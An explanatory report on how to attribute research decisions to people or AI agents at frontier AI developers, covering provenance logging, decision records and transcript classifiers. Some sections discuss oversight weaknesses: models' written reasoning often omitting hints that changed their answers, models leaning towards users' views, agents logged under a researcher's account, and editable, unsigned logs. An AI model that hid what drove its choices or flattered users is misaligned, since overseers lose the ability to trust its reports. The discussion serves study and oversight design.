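# Attributing experiment design, research decisions and ideas to AI systems

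## What a research decision is, and why code counts miss it

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now use those models in their own research. A researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI who wants code, an experiment or an analysis can give the job to an agent, an AI system that works towards a goal over many steps by taking actions such as editing code or launching runs. The session leaves a transcript, the stored text of what the person and the agent wrote, including the agent's actions. Much of this work supports training runs, in which a model learns from data by adjusting its internal parameters. Researchers use small runs as experiments and apply what they learn to the large run that produces the next model.

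Developers publish how much of their code AI writes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that by November 2026 more than 90% of newly merged code at Anthropic came from Claude, the company's own model. That figure does not show who proposed the hypotheses, chose the experiments or judged the results.

Who makes research decisions matters to anyone worried or hopeful about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and develop their own successors, which then do the same. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that Claude could already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but lagged well behind them in choosing goals. OpenAI's two research milestones differ in the same way. According to Fortune (2026),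 the "automated research intern" that OpenAI said it had achieved in September carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, while the automated researcher it wants by March 2028 would set its own research questions. A company could move from the first to the second without any change in the share of its code written by AI.

### Six kinds of research work

In _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI broke the job of a frontier AI researcher into more than sixty tasks and sorted them into six kinds of work: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. The approach comes from O*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to study automation. Its closest entry to an AI researcher includes tasks as vague as analysing problems to find hardware and software solutions, which are little help in identifying what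 AI has taken over.

The six kinds roughly follow the course of a project. Deciding means choosing which problems get people's time and computing power. Design means turning a problem into a test that could give an answer, and building means producing what the test needs, mostly code and data. Besides starting runs, Epoch AI counts as running the work of monitoring them, rescuing them when something goes wrong, keeping large clusters of machines working, and keeping finished models available to the public. Analysis means working out what the results mean. Communication means sharing them with the rest of the company, for instance in a memo, and then someone has to decide what to try next.

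*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same cycle in four stages, and its examples illustrate how different the work is at each stage. A research idea might concern how a system will behave on a new test, whether a technique will improve performance, or what causes some odd behaviour. Monitoring a large training run takes a different skill, which relies on rules of thumb and improvised interventions.

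Epoch AI acknowledges that its list describes how people work now. Agents might not need memos if they can share information another way, and future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like a human research project.

Decisions come up in all six kinds of work, not only in the one called "decide". Someone watching a run has to judge whether a strange curve justifies stopping it, and someone analysing the output has to judge whether to believe it. These judgements call for research taste, which is skill at choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated it. It tried to split tasks that call for taste more finely, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about them.

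### What counts as a decision

A research decision is a choice that settles what a research project does next. Six types cover most of what happens in a project:

- The question fixes what the project tries to find out.
- A hypothesis is a proposed answer that a test could support or sink.
- The choice of experiment picks one test out of the many that would bear on the hypothesis. It includes the controls, meaning the comparison runs that hold everything else fixed.
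- A launch commits computing power to a run. Stopping a run early, or letting it go on, is the same sort of choice made later.
- An interpretation settles what the results mean and whether to trust them.
- A scale-up takes a change that worked in small runs and puts it into a large one, where a mistake costs far more.

An idea is a proposed question, hypothesis or method, whether or not anyone acts on it. An agent can generate fifty ideas in an afternoon without making a decision, if a person chooses which one to run. Selection may be scarcer than ideas. Favaro and Clark describe a surge of new ideas, initiatives and tools among Anthropic's staff since they began working with highly capable models, far more than the company can pursue.

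Many choices are too minor to count as research decisions. Which file to edit or what to name a variable does not normally change a project's direction. The learning rate (how large a step the model takes each time it adjusts its parameters) is also a routine setting in most experiments. But in an experiment that compares two training methods, a learning rate that happens to suit one of them can determine the result. The type of choice is therefore not enough to tell whether it counts, and somebody has to ask whether a different choice would have changed the project's direction.

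The wording of an instruction also determines how many decisions a person delegates. Anthropic's essay describes how the company gives people more open-ended work as they gain experience. A newcomer might be asked to fix a broken export button. Someone more experienced is told that the network slows down under heavy load and has to work out how to investigate. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. A person could give an agent any of these tasks in about the same number of words, but in the last case the agent would make nearly all the decisions about direction that the person makes in the first.

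Pistillo and colleagues divide decisions differently, into two functions. Direction-setting means deciding which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Authorization means approving go/no-go choices whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong, such as a costly training run, a scale-up, a deployment, or weaker oversight of agents. Launching a run needs authorization in this sense only when the run is expensive. Interpreting results has no obvious place in either function, which seems like a gap, because misinterpreting one experiment affects the choice of the next. Authorization also covers choices that are not research decisions. Relaxing the monitoring of agents, for example, is a serious choice, but it doesn't determine what a research project does next, and Pistillo and colleagues note that Epoch AI's task list also leaves it out.

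### What a code share leaves out

Suppose a researcher tells an agent, "Check whether the order of the training data explains the drop in maths scores, and plot the result." The agent might write a script to reorder the data, configuration files for several dozen runs, code to test each trained model and draw the plots, and automatic checks on all of these. The agent would have written all of this, which could easily come to a few thousand lines, but the person gave the direction.

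In the reverse case, the agent suggests in a sentence that data order is to blame. The researcher does not want an agent touching a shared cluster that day, so they type the forty lines for a quick test by hand. The person wrote all the code, but the hypothesis came from the agent. A project can combine a high AI code share with human direction, or a low one with AI direction, so the share alone is no evidence of who directed the work.

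Two cases at Anthropic also show how code counts can miss research decisions, whether the count is large or small. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. That is a lot of code, but Anthropic does not report who first proposed going after those errors, which was the research decision. In the other case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude the problem with little more than some text and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting after another, traced the crash to a single obscure debugging flag, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The fix was presumably tiny, so a line count would barely reflect Claude's series of choices about what to test next.

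Measures of volume have the same problem, and they also favour quantity over quality. Anthropic concedes this about lines of code, and says the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An October 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog included a guess that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate lots of low-value code. One reader asked why, since the post counted only code committed to the relevant repositories. Counting agents' working time does not help much either. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in November 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues. But eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reported that when OpenAI published an earlier version of that figure, high-level planning was only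 a small part of the agents' work, which was mostly coding, evaluation, troubleshooting and watching runs.

Code counts are useful because a company can compute them automatically and compare them from one quarter to the next. They were more useful when the numbers were low, since a share above 90% has little room left to rise. Pistillo and colleagues consider such measures saturated or about to be, and they expect any ratio of AI to human effort to be inflated from now on. Their example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equation, a famous open problem in mathematics, for which the company ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours. The agents produced 130 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. The token count does not measure how much of the mathematical direction came from people.

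Several groups want figures about decisions instead. OpenAI argues in *Research acceleration* (2026) that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are driving research inside the companies, so that people can have a say in how AI develops. Forecasters complain that they mostly extend trends in whatever is easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of the software tasks that AI can finish. Epoch AI drew up its task list partly to track the fraction of research work that AI does, since many experts expect fully automated AI research to speed up progress massively. People who draft rules need to know what a rule could refer to. Chan and colleagues expect that policymakers may have to decide what companies must report and whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and a minimum expressed in lines of code would be pointless. Pistillo and colleagues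 propose that companies list the go/no-go decisions they reserve for people and disclose every case in which an agent made one anyway. Companies may resist, because data on who makes high-stakes decisions would expose internal strategy, as Chan and colleagues point out. They suggest confidential reporting to governments. No one has much idea yet what number should trigger a limit, and according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds for its own automation metrics.

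### An invented project, decision by decision

This project and its numbers are invented. A developer has added a large amount of code to its models' training data, and the new model is worse at maths than the old one. One researcher and one AI agent investigate why. Computing use is measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor, the usual chip for this work, running for an hour.

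| | Type of decision | What the person does | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question | Asks why a model loses maths skill when code data is added | Nothing |
| 2 | Hypothesis | Remarks that the order of the data may matter | Proposes that data order is the cause |
| 3 | Choice of experiment | Accepts the experiment at the top of the agent's list | Ranks six possible experiments |
| 4 | Choice of experiment | Nothing | Sets the controls |
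| 5 | Launch | Nothing | Launches 40 small runs, 2,000 GPU-hours in all |
| 6 | Launch | Nothing | Stops 12 of the runs early |
| 7 | Interpretation | Spots a confound and asks for another control | Drafts the conclusion |
| 8 | Scale-up | Puts the change into a 98,000 GPU-hour training run | Nothing |

A confound is another difference between runs that could explain the result. In decision 7, the agent's script for reordering the data also removed duplicate code files, so the runs with the new order used less code. Their better maths scores might come from the new order or from the smaller amount of code. The person asks for another set of runs that removes the same files but keeps the old order. This request fixes a flaw in the controls, which the agent had set without anyone checking them.

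The agent writes practically all the code in this project. Its share of the code would be the same even if the person had dictated the hypothesis, specified each control and approved every launch.

Some rows of the table are still hard to attribute. The person's remark that order may matter is vaguer than the agent's claim that order is the cause, but the agent might never have considered order without that remark. The table also doesn't show whether the person weighed all six experiments before accepting the top one or only glanced at the list. The launches are simpler because the agent started the 40 runs and stopped 12 of them, although someone must have given it permission to use the computing power.

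The agent received the remark about data order during the session, so the transcript includes it. But the person's reasons for choosing this question, and for judging the change ready for a 98,000 GPU-hour run, may have come from meetings that had no transcript.

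## Logging who proposed, chose and launched an experiment

Transcripts alone will not establish who made each decision in a project, so a company that wants to know later can have its staff and software record this at the time. A log entry showing who proposed a decision, what material the proposal was based on, and who approved it is a provenance record. Computer scientists designed records like this before AI agents did any research, mainly so that people could check where a dataset or chart came from.

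### The PROV model

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general model of provenance called PROV. Its formal specification, *PROV-DM*, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data or a thing, which others can use to judge how far to trust it. *PROV-DM* is one of twelve PROV documents, and Dublin Core's catalogue entry, *PROV*, lists four of them as full W3C Recommendations.

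The model has three basic parts. An entity is a thing of any kind, including a conceptual one, such as a file or a hypothesis. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity, such as a person, a program or an organisation. This definition covers far more than AI agents, so "PROV agent" will refer to an agent in this wider sense.

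*PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains the PROV model with the example of a newspaper chart. A blogger called Betty thinks she has spotted an error in a chart of crime statistics, so she looks up the chart's provenance. The record shows that one activity combined a government dataset with a list of regions and another drew the chart from the result. It also shows that Derek, acting on behalf of the chart company he works for, was responsible for both activities. Betty can now ask whether the error came from the government's data or from Derek's work on it.

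A few relations between the three parts cover most of what PROV can express. The examples below apply them to the invented project on maths scores.

| PROV relation | Meaning | In the invented project |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity drew on an entity | The ranking of experiments used the researcher's remark about data order |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity produced an entity | The ranking produced a list of six experiments |
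| wasDerivedFrom | One entity owes its content, at least partly, to another | The settings for the 40 runs come from the top item on the list |
| wasAssociatedWith | A PROV agent had some responsibility for an activity | The AI agent for the ranking, the researcher for the choice |
| wasAttributedTo | A PROV agent had some responsibility for an entity | The AI agent for the list |
| actedOnBehalfOf | One PROV agent worked for another | The AI agent for the researcher, the researcher for the company |

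PROV can also record when an activity started or an entity was created, and plans, which are procedures that somebody followed. The most useful extra for showing who made a decision is the role, which describes what a PROV agent did in an activity. But PROV does not define any particular roles, so a company would have to decide for itself that "proposer" and "approver" are roles, and what someone has to do to count as either.

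PROV also doesn't show how responsibility is divided. When several PROV agents share an activity, the record lists them all with no indication of how much each contributed. For decision 2 of the invented project, PROV could store the agent's hypothesis as derived from the researcher's remark, or as a separate entity with no link to it. PROV has no rule for ideas that two parties formed in dialogue, so whoever writes the record has to choose.

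### Adding AI agents

PROV agents can be software, so an AI system fits into the 2013 model without change, but the model lacks vocabulary for how an AI system reaches an output. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) added that vocabulary in *PROV-AGENT*. Most of them work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where researchers are trying out AI agents in metal 3D printing.

Their extension makes the AI agent a special type of PROV agent. Each time the agent uses a tool, the software logs an activity. If the tool calls an AI model, the software also logs that call, with the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. The software links these records to the ordinary steps of the workflow, so a user can trace a final result back through the model's responses to the raw data. To set up this automatic logging, programmers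 add one line above each tool's code and send model calls through a small piece of software that copies what goes in and out.

In the printing workflow, a physics model predicts how several possible settings would affect the next layer of a metal part, a scoring routine rates the predictions, and an AI agent picks one. The choice feeds into the decision about the following layer, so an early mistake can spread. One sample query covers what the agent decided for layer 2, which options it had and what reasoning it gave. Someone would want to ask similar questions about a research decision. The evaluation was preliminary. The queries ran on a workflow that imitates the printing process, and the live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development.

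The query about options works because a program generated the options before the agent saw them. An agent that designs experiments usually writes its own list and may discard some possibilities before writing anything. The human in the demonstration also has little to do beyond entering the experiment's setup. PROV-DfA, an earlier extension of PROV that Souza and colleagues cite, covers human actions in workflows that people steer. Research with an AI agent needs both extensions because the person and the agent take turns.

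A log of every prompt and response still leaves open which of them made a difference. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, sort the links in a provenance record by how they came into existence:

- Software emits an instrumented link while the agent runs. That the agent opened a certain file is a fact of this sort.
- A person or a model adds an inferred link afterwards, by judgement or by experiment. Whether the file changed the agent's choice always falls here.
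- The agent itself reports a declared link, for instance by citing a document as its source. This is the weakest evidence, since a citation need not support the claim it accompanies.

In the invented project, software could log that the researcher's remark was in the agent's input when it ranked the experiments. This wouldn't show that the remark influenced the ranking. Wang and colleagues leave time order out of their list of relations because one event can come before another without influencing it. They also separate influence from support. A false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without giving any good reason for it. Influence matters more for attribution, because an experiment can come from a bad argument.

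### What experiment trackers store

Machine-learning teams already log their runs in detail with experiment trackers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases. With a few lines in the training script, the tracker stores the code version, settings, metrics (such as the maths score at intervals during training), output files, start and end times, and the user account that launched the run. This is most of what someone needs to repeat a run or compare two. The Oak Ridge system can also take in data from MLflow, so a company would not have to replace its tracker to build a fuller record.

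In the invented project, decision 5 would create 40 entries in the tracker, and decision 6 would appear as 12 runs that ended early. Decision 3 would be nearly invisible. A tracker creates an entry when a run begins, so the five experiments that the researcher passed over would have no entries. The agent's reason for its ranking and the remark about data order would also be missing. A careful researcher could put all this in the tracker's free-text notes field, but a run goes ahead even if nobody fills it in.

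If the agent works through the researcher's login, the tracker will list the researcher as the person who launched all 40 runs, even though the agent launched them. Giving each agent a separate account would be an easy fix. Souza and colleagues similarly give every AI agent its own identifier.

### A decision record, filled in

A record of a decision needs the facts that trackers leave out, plus a few that they already include. The table lists eight fields, with example values from decision 3 of the invented project, in which the agent ranked six experiments and the researcher accepted the top one.

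| Field | What belongs in it | Entry for decision 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Options considered | Every option that anyone put forward, including rejected ones | (1) Spread the code evenly through training instead of leaving it to the end: chosen. (2) Halve the amount of code. (3) Score the old and new models on a second maths test. (4) Replace the code with ordinary text. (5) Lower the learning rate. (6) Repeat the comparison with larger models |
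| Proposer | The person or AI system that put the options forward, with the model version | The AI agent, which listed and ranked all six |
| Material the proposer had seen | Messages, files and stored notes available to the proposer beforehand | The researcher's remark that data order may matter, both models' maths scores, a description of the training data, two internal memos on earlier work with code |
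| Reason given | The reason, who wrote it and when | From the agent, before any run: the drop appears only late in training, when most of the code arrives |
| Approver | Whoever could have refused, and what they did | The researcher, who replied "go with the first one" and did not mention the others |
| Standing permission | Any general rule that lets an agent act without asking | The agent may launch small runs of up to 3,000 GPU-hours in total for this project |
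| Compute committed | The expected cost of the choice | About 2,000 GPU-hours, none of them spent yet |
| Time | When the proposal and the approval came | Proposal at 14:05, approval at 14:09 |

The record includes the rejected options because a choice is hard to judge without its alternatives. Scoring two existing models on a second maths test would have taken very little compute and could have shown that the drop was a quirk of the first test. A colleague who reads this record might reasonably ask why the researcher went straight to a 2,000 GPU-hour experiment, but nothing in the tracker would prompt that question.

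The times are also weak evidence of how carefully the researcher approved the choice. Four minutes is enough time to read six short options but not to think hard about them. However, the researcher may have been considering the same six experiments all week. A company could add a field for what the approver looked at, but people would probably resent it and fill it in badly.

Standing permission matters more at decision 5, when the agent launched the 40 runs and the person did nothing. The record would have no individual approver. It would instead include the 3,000 GPU-hour rule and whoever set it, perhaps a manager who had never heard of this project. Without the standing-permission field, a reader could think the launch was unauthorised or that the researcher had approved it.

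Launches like this are likely to become more common if AI researchers behave like other users of AI agents. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzed millions of interactions from its users in general, experienced users of the coding tool Claude Code let it act without case-by-case approval more often than newcomers did. In the longest sessions, the time Claude worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. A person who approves a whole session in advance will be logged as the approver of many choices they never saw.

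Software could fill in most of the record, since it already has the times, accounts, estimated cost, the agent's list and the files the agent opened. A company could store all of this in PROV's terms, with "proposer" and "approver" as roles. The remaining entries, which bear most directly on whose idea it was, depend on somebody's honesty or memory.

### Ideas from meetings and reasons written afterwards

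The researcher's remark about data order may have come from a colleague's talk the week before, or from a chat with a different AI system the previous evening. The record for decision 3 starts with the remark, so it credits the researcher with an idea that could be someone else's. Every log misses what happened before it began, and this affects credit for people's ideas more than for an agent's, because a person brings years of earlier conversations to the session. Software can list nearly everything an agent received during a session, though not what the model learned in training.

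Some of the missing history can be recovered. According to the newspaper Mint, Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal documents to measure how much of its research AI leads, so a company's chat system can serve as part of the record. A conversation over lunch becomes part of the record only if somebody writes it down. A researcher could add a line such as "heard this in Tuesday's meeting", which takes a few seconds and is better than nothing, although it is a self-report.

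The reasons people give for choosing an experiment can change after they see the results. Suppose the order experiment works, and a month later the researcher writes in a memo that the team chose it because it was the cleanest test of the leading hypothesis. It may have been, but the record made at 14:09 shows only that the researcher took the first item on a list. This can happen without anyone lying, because people who know how an experiment turned out find it hard to remember how uncertain they were before it started.

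A company should record the reason for an experiment before the first run begins, much as medical researchers register the plan of a trial before they collect data. If somebody adds a reason later, the record should show that. In PROV, a bundle is a named set of provenance statements that can have provenance of its own, so a company can log who wrote a record, and when, separately from the decision that the record describes.

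Timestamps are weak evidence if the people or agents recorded in a log can also edit it. Wang and colleagues reviewed descriptions of agent-tracing tools and found none that reported signing logs or making later changes detectable. They conclude that a log is only as trustworthy as whoever holds it. Their evidence here is thinner than elsewhere in the survey, because several of the works on agent logging had not yet been peer reviewed, and a tool may have a safeguard that its description omits. But the concern is practical for AI developers, which would hold the logs, employ the people recorded in them and publish the resulting percentages.

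### Stated reasons and what drove the choice

The "reason given" field has a further weakness when an AI system fills it in. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Wang and colleagues argue against treating that text as a record of how the model reached its decision. The model produces the reasoning just as it produces the answer, and the reasoning doesn't directly show the computation behind either. A model can cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored note it never mentions.

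Experiments support the worry. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, for example in metadata attached to the question. When the hint led a model to switch to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned using the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The percentages may not carry over to current research use, because both models date from early 2025 and are well behind the ones AI companies now use for research, and because multiple-choice questions are much simpler than choosing an experiment. Even so, the result is a good reason not to take a model's account of its reasons on trust.

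In decision 3, the agent said it put data order first because the drop appears late in training. But it may have done so because the researcher had just mentioned data order, since models often lean towards what their users seem to think. If so, the researcher influenced the choice of experiment more than the record shows, and was partly approving their own idea.

The company could estimate the remark's influence by rerunning the agent's ranking 20 times with the remark in its input and 20 times without it, keeping everything else the same. If data order came top 18 times with the remark and 17 times without it, the remark hardly mattered. If it came top only 4 times without the remark, the remark probably decided the ranking. The repeats are necessary because the same model can give different answers to the same input. Wang and colleagues describe removing something and replaying the run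 as the way to establish that one step depended on another.

A replay requires the same model version, files and stored notes, and a company may have retired or changed any of them by the time someone asks. A replay can show that the remark affected the agent's choice, but not how. It also takes computing power, so nobody will replay every decision. It would be sensible to replay a small random sample, along with every decision that led to a run that used a lot of computing power.

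People's stated reasons are not reliable either, and nobody can rerun a researcher's afternoon 20 times without the agent's list to see whether they would have come up with the same experiment. An investigator can therefore measure how much the researcher influenced the agent, but has only the researcher's word for how much the agent influenced them.

### Agents that instruct agents, and shared memory

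The invented project has one agent. On a larger project, a researcher might give a goal to a lead agent, which divides it among several others. One of these proposes the data-order experiment, the lead agent accepts it, and another agent launches the runs. PROV's "acted on behalf of" relation records the chain of command well enough, since each agent acted for the one above it and the lead agent acted for the researcher.

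The chain of instruction does not show who made the decision. If the record names only the researcher at the top, it looks as if a person chose an experiment that no person saw. If it names only the agent that proposed the experiment, it leaves out the lead agent's choice among the proposals, which may have taken more judgement than proposing it. The proposer and approver fields should therefore name the agents that proposed and approved the experiment. The record should also include the chain of instruction and the last point at which a person could have refused.

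Identifying which agent's contribution changed the outcome is harder still. Wang and colleagues point out that a log can record that a subordinate agent sent a message, but not whether the outcome would have been different without it. If three agents independently suggested data order, removing any one of them from a replay would change nothing, and an investigator who stopped there could conclude that none of them was responsible.

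Shared memory can erase the origin of an idea. Many agents save notes that they or other agents read in later sessions. Suppose a researcher says on Monday that data order may matter, and an agent saves this as "data order affects maths scores". On Thursday another agent, working for someone else, reads the note and proposes an experiment on data order. The log for Thursday's session correctly lists an AI system as the proposer and the stored note as material it had seen, but neither the log nor the note shows that the idea came from the researcher or that it was tentative.

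Recording the author and session with every note would solve much of this, provided that the memory store also keeps old versions. Otherwise, anyone who wants to know how a note changed has to infer it. The origin of an AI system's idea can also be lost when people pass the idea on. A researcher who reads an agent's summary on Monday and suggests its main point in a meeting on Thursday will probably get the credit, and may believe that they thought of it.

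### What it costs, and what to log

Logging everything is expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, consider a bank that uses agents to sign up new clients. If it logged every model call, reasoning step, tool use and exchange between agents, they expect the cost of storing and processing the data would become impractical. The data would also be scattered among several parties that do not share it. Logging is easier for an AI developer, which often runs the model, the tools and the computers itself, but it also has a great many agents.

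Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor checks all their actions before they take effect. Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion agent "decisions" that month, of which the monitor blocked about one in 47,000. The 1 billion figure is not a count of research decisions made by AI systems, though it could easily be read as one.

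The word probably refers to something much smaller, a single action such as running a command or editing a file. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the same billion decisions and the same block rate, and in both accounts the monitor checks actions before they take effect. If all of the billion came from those 30,000 agents working around the clock, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds, which is plausible for commands and file edits but far too fast for choices of hypothesis. The invented project has eight research decisions, and its agent might take several hundred actions to carry them out.

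Research decisions are a tiny fraction of what agents do, so records of them take up almost no space. Keeping them mainly takes people's attention and the effort of picking out the few choices that deserve a record. If researchers have to fill in a form for every minor setting, they will stop taking the form seriously, and an agent that asks for confirmation at each step is much less useful.

A company could require a record whenever a launch commits more than a certain amount of computing power, say 1,000 GPU-hours. Software can apply that rule without anyone's judgement, as long as it adds related runs together, since each of the 40 small runs used only about 50 GPU-hours. In the invented project, the rule would cover the launch of those runs and the final scale-up. It would miss the other six decisions, including the hypothesis and the interpretation, which took no computing power to make.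 The company would have to rely on people and agents to flag those, or use a classifier to assign decisions from the transcripts afterwards, as Anthropic has done with coding sessions.

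## Assigning decisions to the person or the AI from session transcripts

A company that kept no provenance records can still have a model judge from its transcripts who made each decision. Anthropic did this with Claude Code users in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Hitzig, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), which covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether people without coding experience can direct an agent through technical work, but they also counted decisions.

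### How the classifier works

The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with written instructions. It reads a session, lists all the meaningful decisions in it, and sorts them into planning and execution decisions. Planning decisions settle what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions settle which files to change, what code to write, which programming language to use and which commands to run. The classifier then assigns each decision to the user or to Claude, which gives the user's share of the planning decisions and of the execution decisions in each session.

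Suppose a user types, "Find out why the export is slow, and leave the database alone." Claude tests the code, decides to store some results so the program doesn't compute them twice, and picks a file for the new code. The classifier might list two planning decisions by the user (investigate the export, don't touch the database), one planning decision by Claude (store the results) and one execution decision by Claude (the choice of file). The user would then have made 67% of the planning decisions and none of the execution decisions.

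On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and which approach to take) and about 20% of the execution decisions. Hitzig and colleagues conclude that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. This slightly overstates the split, because Claude made about 30% of the planning decisions.

The line between planning and execution also differs from the line between research decisions and minor ones. In the invented project on maths scores, the agent launched and stopped training runs by running commands. The classifier would probably count these choices as execution, like the choice of a file name, even though the launch committed 2,000 GPU-hours. A user could therefore make every choice that the classifier counts as planning and still leave the launches to the agent.

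### Who decides, and how much Claude does per prompt

The study also measured delegation by counting Claude's actions after each prompt, which didn't require a model to judge anything. A typical session had about four rounds, each consisting of a user prompt and the work Claude did in response. Claude took around 10 actions per prompt on average, such as reading a file or running a command. It took about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. Hitzig and colleagues found that about 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt.

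This pattern is some evidence that the classifier's labels are meaningful, since random labels would not correlate with the number of actions. But the two measures may not be fully independent. A long run of actions gives Claude more room to describe its choices, and the classifier may then list more decisions and credit them to Claude.

The number of actions an AI takes is a poor guide to who is deciding. A prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output in sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and about 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. The expertise rating depends partly on how precisely users frame their directions, so a long run of work can follow a very precise prompt as well as a vague one. An AI researcher who writes half a page of specifications and a colleague who types "improve the maths score" might both keep an agent working all afternoon.

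### Checking the labels

Hitzig and colleagues checked their classifiers against telemetry, the data the software records automatically in every session. In more than 90% of the sessions that a classifier labelled as creating or modifying code, telemetry showed changed lines of code. This is a good check on the labels for type of work, but telemetry can't be used to check the decision classifier because it doesn't record who thought of something.

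The second check compared the classifiers with a stronger reference model, which agreed with them on "the majority of sessions". That phrase, from the main text, covers all the study's classifiers together and could mean 55% or 95%, though an appendix gives detailed validation results. Two judges who each assigned 70% of decisions to the user at random would agree 58% of the time by chance.

Researchers correct for chance agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Two judges who each give 70% of decisions to the user and agree on 80% of them have a kappa of about 0.48. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studies what AI models do when a user disputes one of their claims. A model and a human coder labelled 320 responses according to whether the AI maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced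 its claim. Their kappa was 0.52, compared with 0.54 for two human coders who both labelled 100 of the responses. When the researchers merged the four outcomes into two, roughly keeping the claim or dropping it, the kappa between model and human rose to 0.67. So a model can be nearly as consistent as a person at this sort of labelling, but people aren't very consistent at it either. Judging whether a disputed claim survived is probably easier than judging who came up with an approach.

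Classification errors also bias the average shares. If the classifier assigns a fraction *e* of each party's decisions to the other, the users' true share is (measured share − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*). With 10% of labels wrong, a measured planning share of 70% would mean a true share of 75%, and a measured execution share of 20% would mean 12.5%. With 20% wrong, users would have made about 83% of the planning decisions and none of the execution decisions. If the classifier instead credited users with 30% of Claude's planning decisions and never made the opposite mistake, the measured 70% would mean a true share of about 57%.

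Hitzig and colleagues have no human labels that they treat as ground truth, because they think Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably. That is a fair worry about the longest sessions, but a typical session has four prompts and roughly 10,000 words of output from Claude, which someone could read in under an hour. A few people could label several hundred such sessions in a month or two. No researcher at Anthropic reads users' transcripts, but privacy need not prevent the labeling, because the study already takes example sessions from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of people's sessions with coding agents. Human labels would show how many cases are hard, though they wouldn't settle them.

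### Missing sessions and missing history

The 70% figure is for the general public, not AI researchers at a developer. Anthropic could infer the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions, and among those, software and data jobs were the largest group, followed by business and finance, arts and media, management, and the sciences. More than half of all sessions consisted of writing, fixing or testing code. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months, so the public's mix of work was changing quickly. It is hard to guess how AI researchers would differ. They know their subject, so they might specify more of the plan, but they may also be more willing to leave planning to an agent, which may be a newer model than the public has.

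The study also excludes "headless" sessions, which run from a single prompt on the command line with no back-and-forth with a person, and any use of Claude Code through software development kits or other companies' code editors. Hitzig and colleagues explain that much of this activity comes from automated pipelines, and that even when a person is present, Anthropic cannot see the whole session. They say the excluded usage is a substantial share of activity and want to measure it in future.

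This is a serious gap for AI research. Presumably few of the thousands of agents working inside Anthropic at any one time have a person typing to them. A person may set the overall goal for a group of agents and make none of the hundreds of smaller choices about approach. If so, the average for interactive sessions would overstate how much people decide across the company's work.

A transcript doesn't record what happened before the session began, so the classifier may credit a user with a plan that Claude wrote the day before and the user pasted in. It may also credit Claude with an approach that a person set out in project notes, if the agent loaded those notes at the start of the session and the classifier overlooks them.

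### Claude as judge, and suggestions that users accept

Claude classifies sessions in which it was one of the two participants, so it might credit too many decisions to itself or too many to the user. The size of either bias in this classifier is unknown. Anthropic could test for these biases by giving the same sessions and instructions to another company's model, or by swapping the names so that the classifier takes the user's messages for the AI's.

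A subtler bias comes from how much each party writes. An agent tends to announce what it is about to do and why, while a person may read a proposal, silently reject two alternatives and type "ok". The classifier can only list decisions that left some trace in the text, so it would miss those rejections. It also selects which decisions count as meaningful, and dividing Claude's choices more finely would lower the user's share even if the session were the same.

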